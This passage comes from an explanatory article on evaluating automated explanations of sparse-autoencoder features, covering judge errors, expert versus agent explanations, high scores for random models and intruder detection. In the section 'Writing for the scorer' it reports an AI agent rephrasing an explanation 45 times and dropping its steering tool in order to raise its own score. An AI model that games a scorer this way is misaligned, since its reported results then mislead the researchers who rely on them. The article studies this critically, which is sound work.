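| Both correct, but the judge errs on sample 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
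| Both "month names in wedding announcements", samples from the top 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, ten random dates include about seven different months if all months are equally common, so a list of those months covers about 58% of new dates. The samples must cover the whole range, as the last row shows, because samples that share a bias produce explanations that share it, and cross-scoring does not detect the bias.

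The result for a single feature is noisy. With 20 texts per sample and an accuracy of about 0.75, each score has a standard error of about 0.10. The bonus has the same standard error if the errors in the four scores are independent, so a bonus below about 0.2 could easily be due to chance. Averaging over 100 features reduces the bonus's standard error to about 0.01, so the method is more useful for judging an explainer or a prompt than for judging one explanation.

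The two samples can also come from different corpora. In one of van der Ben and colleagues' examples, the explanation from the Pile was about bacterial species and infection, and the one from computer code was about computer viruses. In simulation on their own corpora, the explanations scored 0.87 and 0.79. The researchers suggest that the feature represents a broader idea of a virus or infection. If so, both explanations are too narrow, and each would probably do badly on the other's corpus.

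### Whether the judge can use a careful explanation

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built the Claude Haiku agent mentioned earlier, began by reading explanations of the first 50 features in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline, generated the explanations. They judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described input texts when the feature seemed to be about what the model would write next, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of these three used 89 words to list weekdays and time ranges for a pattern they summarize as "temporal information in formal event announcements".

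They then compared Delphi, their agent and human interpretability experts on 27 features. The experts could write test prompts and steer the model as well as read examples, yet their explanations scored far lower on two of the three tests:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

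Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that the experts' explanations were better and that the judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, mishandled them. The experts tried to cover weak activations and exceptions, and the judge may have failed to account for these qualifications. The results for one feature strongly support this view. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

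If half the texts in that test were active, Delphi's score means at least 95% of the active ones fitted "so far". Those texts also fitted the expert's explanation, which includes the same phrase. The expert's explanation could lose points only on inactive texts containing "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in a random sample. A judge that applied both explanations correctly would have given them nearly the same score, so most of the gap must be the judge's error. A program could confirm this by searching the test texts for the three phrases.

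The other reading is that many of the experts' explanations were wrong. An expert can write ten sentences on which the feature behaves as expected and still misjudge how it behaves on ordinary text. For another feature, the expert's explanation scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. Either the judge applied it backwards or the manual tests were unrepresentative. With only 27 features and no independent check of the experts' accuracy, we can't tell from the averages which reading is right.

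A direct test is to have people apply the experts' explanations to the same texts. If people predict the activations well, the judge is at fault, and if they do no better than the judge, the explanations are at fault. An easier check is to split a long explanation into separate yes-or-no questions, one for each condition, and combine the answers with a fixed rule. If this raises the score without changing what the explanation covers, the judge was failing to apply all the conditions when given them together.

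Detection can't properly test an explanation that describes what the model will write next. One expert described a feature as predicting that the next token would relate to applications. This explanation scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input texts.

Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the features limit how high any explanation can score. They cite Tian and colleagues for the claim that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 out of 1,347 is only about 6%. The experts' low scores are not evidence of such a limit either, because the other two methods scored more than 20 points higher on the same features.

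### Writing for the scorer

The agent could score its own explanations while it worked, and this changed how it behaved. On one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row without investigating the feature further, which raised the score by about two percentage points. It rarely used its steering tool, which could have revealed features that are about the output, because steering didn't improve the scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's because the scorer rewarded that style. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi.

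The two-point gain from 45 rephrasings could easily be luck. If the scores of 45 equally good explanations had independent errors with a standard error of 0.03, the best score would be about 0.07 above the average. Rephrasings scored on the same texts have similar errors, so luck would add less than 0.07 here.

One precaution is to choose the explanation on one set of texts and report its score on another. This keeps a lucky fit to the first set from inflating the reported score. The score can still reward wording that exploits the judge's errors, because a judge that misreads qualifications will also misread them on the second set. A different judge, or a person reading a sample of the explanations, can show whether the wording has improved for readers or only for the scorer. Systems that train an explainer on a score, such as SAEExplainer, need the same precaution.

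### Good scores from random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model. The gap was wider for smaller models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

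A model with random weights still produces similar activations for two occurrences of "river", so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "river". The explanation "the word 'river'" is then correct and should score highly. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. The scores measure how well people or models can describe a feature, even if the feature reflects nothing the model learned.

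Heap and colleagues trained the SAE normally and randomized the model under study. Paulo and colleagues instead tested an SAE whose own weights were random, and its explanations scored barely above random explanations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead. They fixed the features' directions at random values in one version, let the directions move only slightly from random starting points in another, and fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active in a third. These versions scored about 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The other parts could still learn, so the features weren't entirely random, but the small gap means a high score is poor evidence that training found the right directions.

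They also built artificial data with 3,200 known features, many of them rare. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although those designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An explanation of an SAE feature can therefore be accurate about that feature and still fail to describe anything the model represents.

Anyone who reports that one SAE or explainer scores higher than another should include a random baseline and repeat the measurement. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that the metrics in SAEBench vary more between repeated runs on the same SAE, and separate good SAEs from bad ones less well, than researchers had assumed.

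### Scoring a feature without explaining it

Intruder detection, from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), measures a feature's interpretability without using an explanation. A person or model sees four texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and tries to identify the one that doesn't. All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the activation range. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

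On 56 features from a small language model, the two researchers picked correctly 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so a model can do most of the scoring. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, which measures whether activating texts have similar embeddings, but its scores were close to chance except for the strongest activations.

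Intruder detection helps locate a fault. If people can spot the intruder easily but the explanation scores badly, the feature has a visible pattern that the explanation or the judge has missed. If nobody can spot it, reading more examples of the same kind is unlikely to produce a better explanation. But the intruder activates some other feature and usually has little in common with the other four texts, so a good result doesn't rule out a gap like the one for March dates.

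In a second version, all five texts activate the feature and the intruder differs only in activation strength. If strong and weak activations had the same meaning, the intruder would be hard to find. When four texts came from the top tenth of the range and the intruder from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B picked the intruder 51% of the time, so for many features the strongest texts differ noticeably from the weakest. For the date feature, the five texts would be four wedding announcements and a court report. If a judge easily picks out the court report, we can tell, before writing an explanation, that wedding announcements are a poor sample of the feature's texts.
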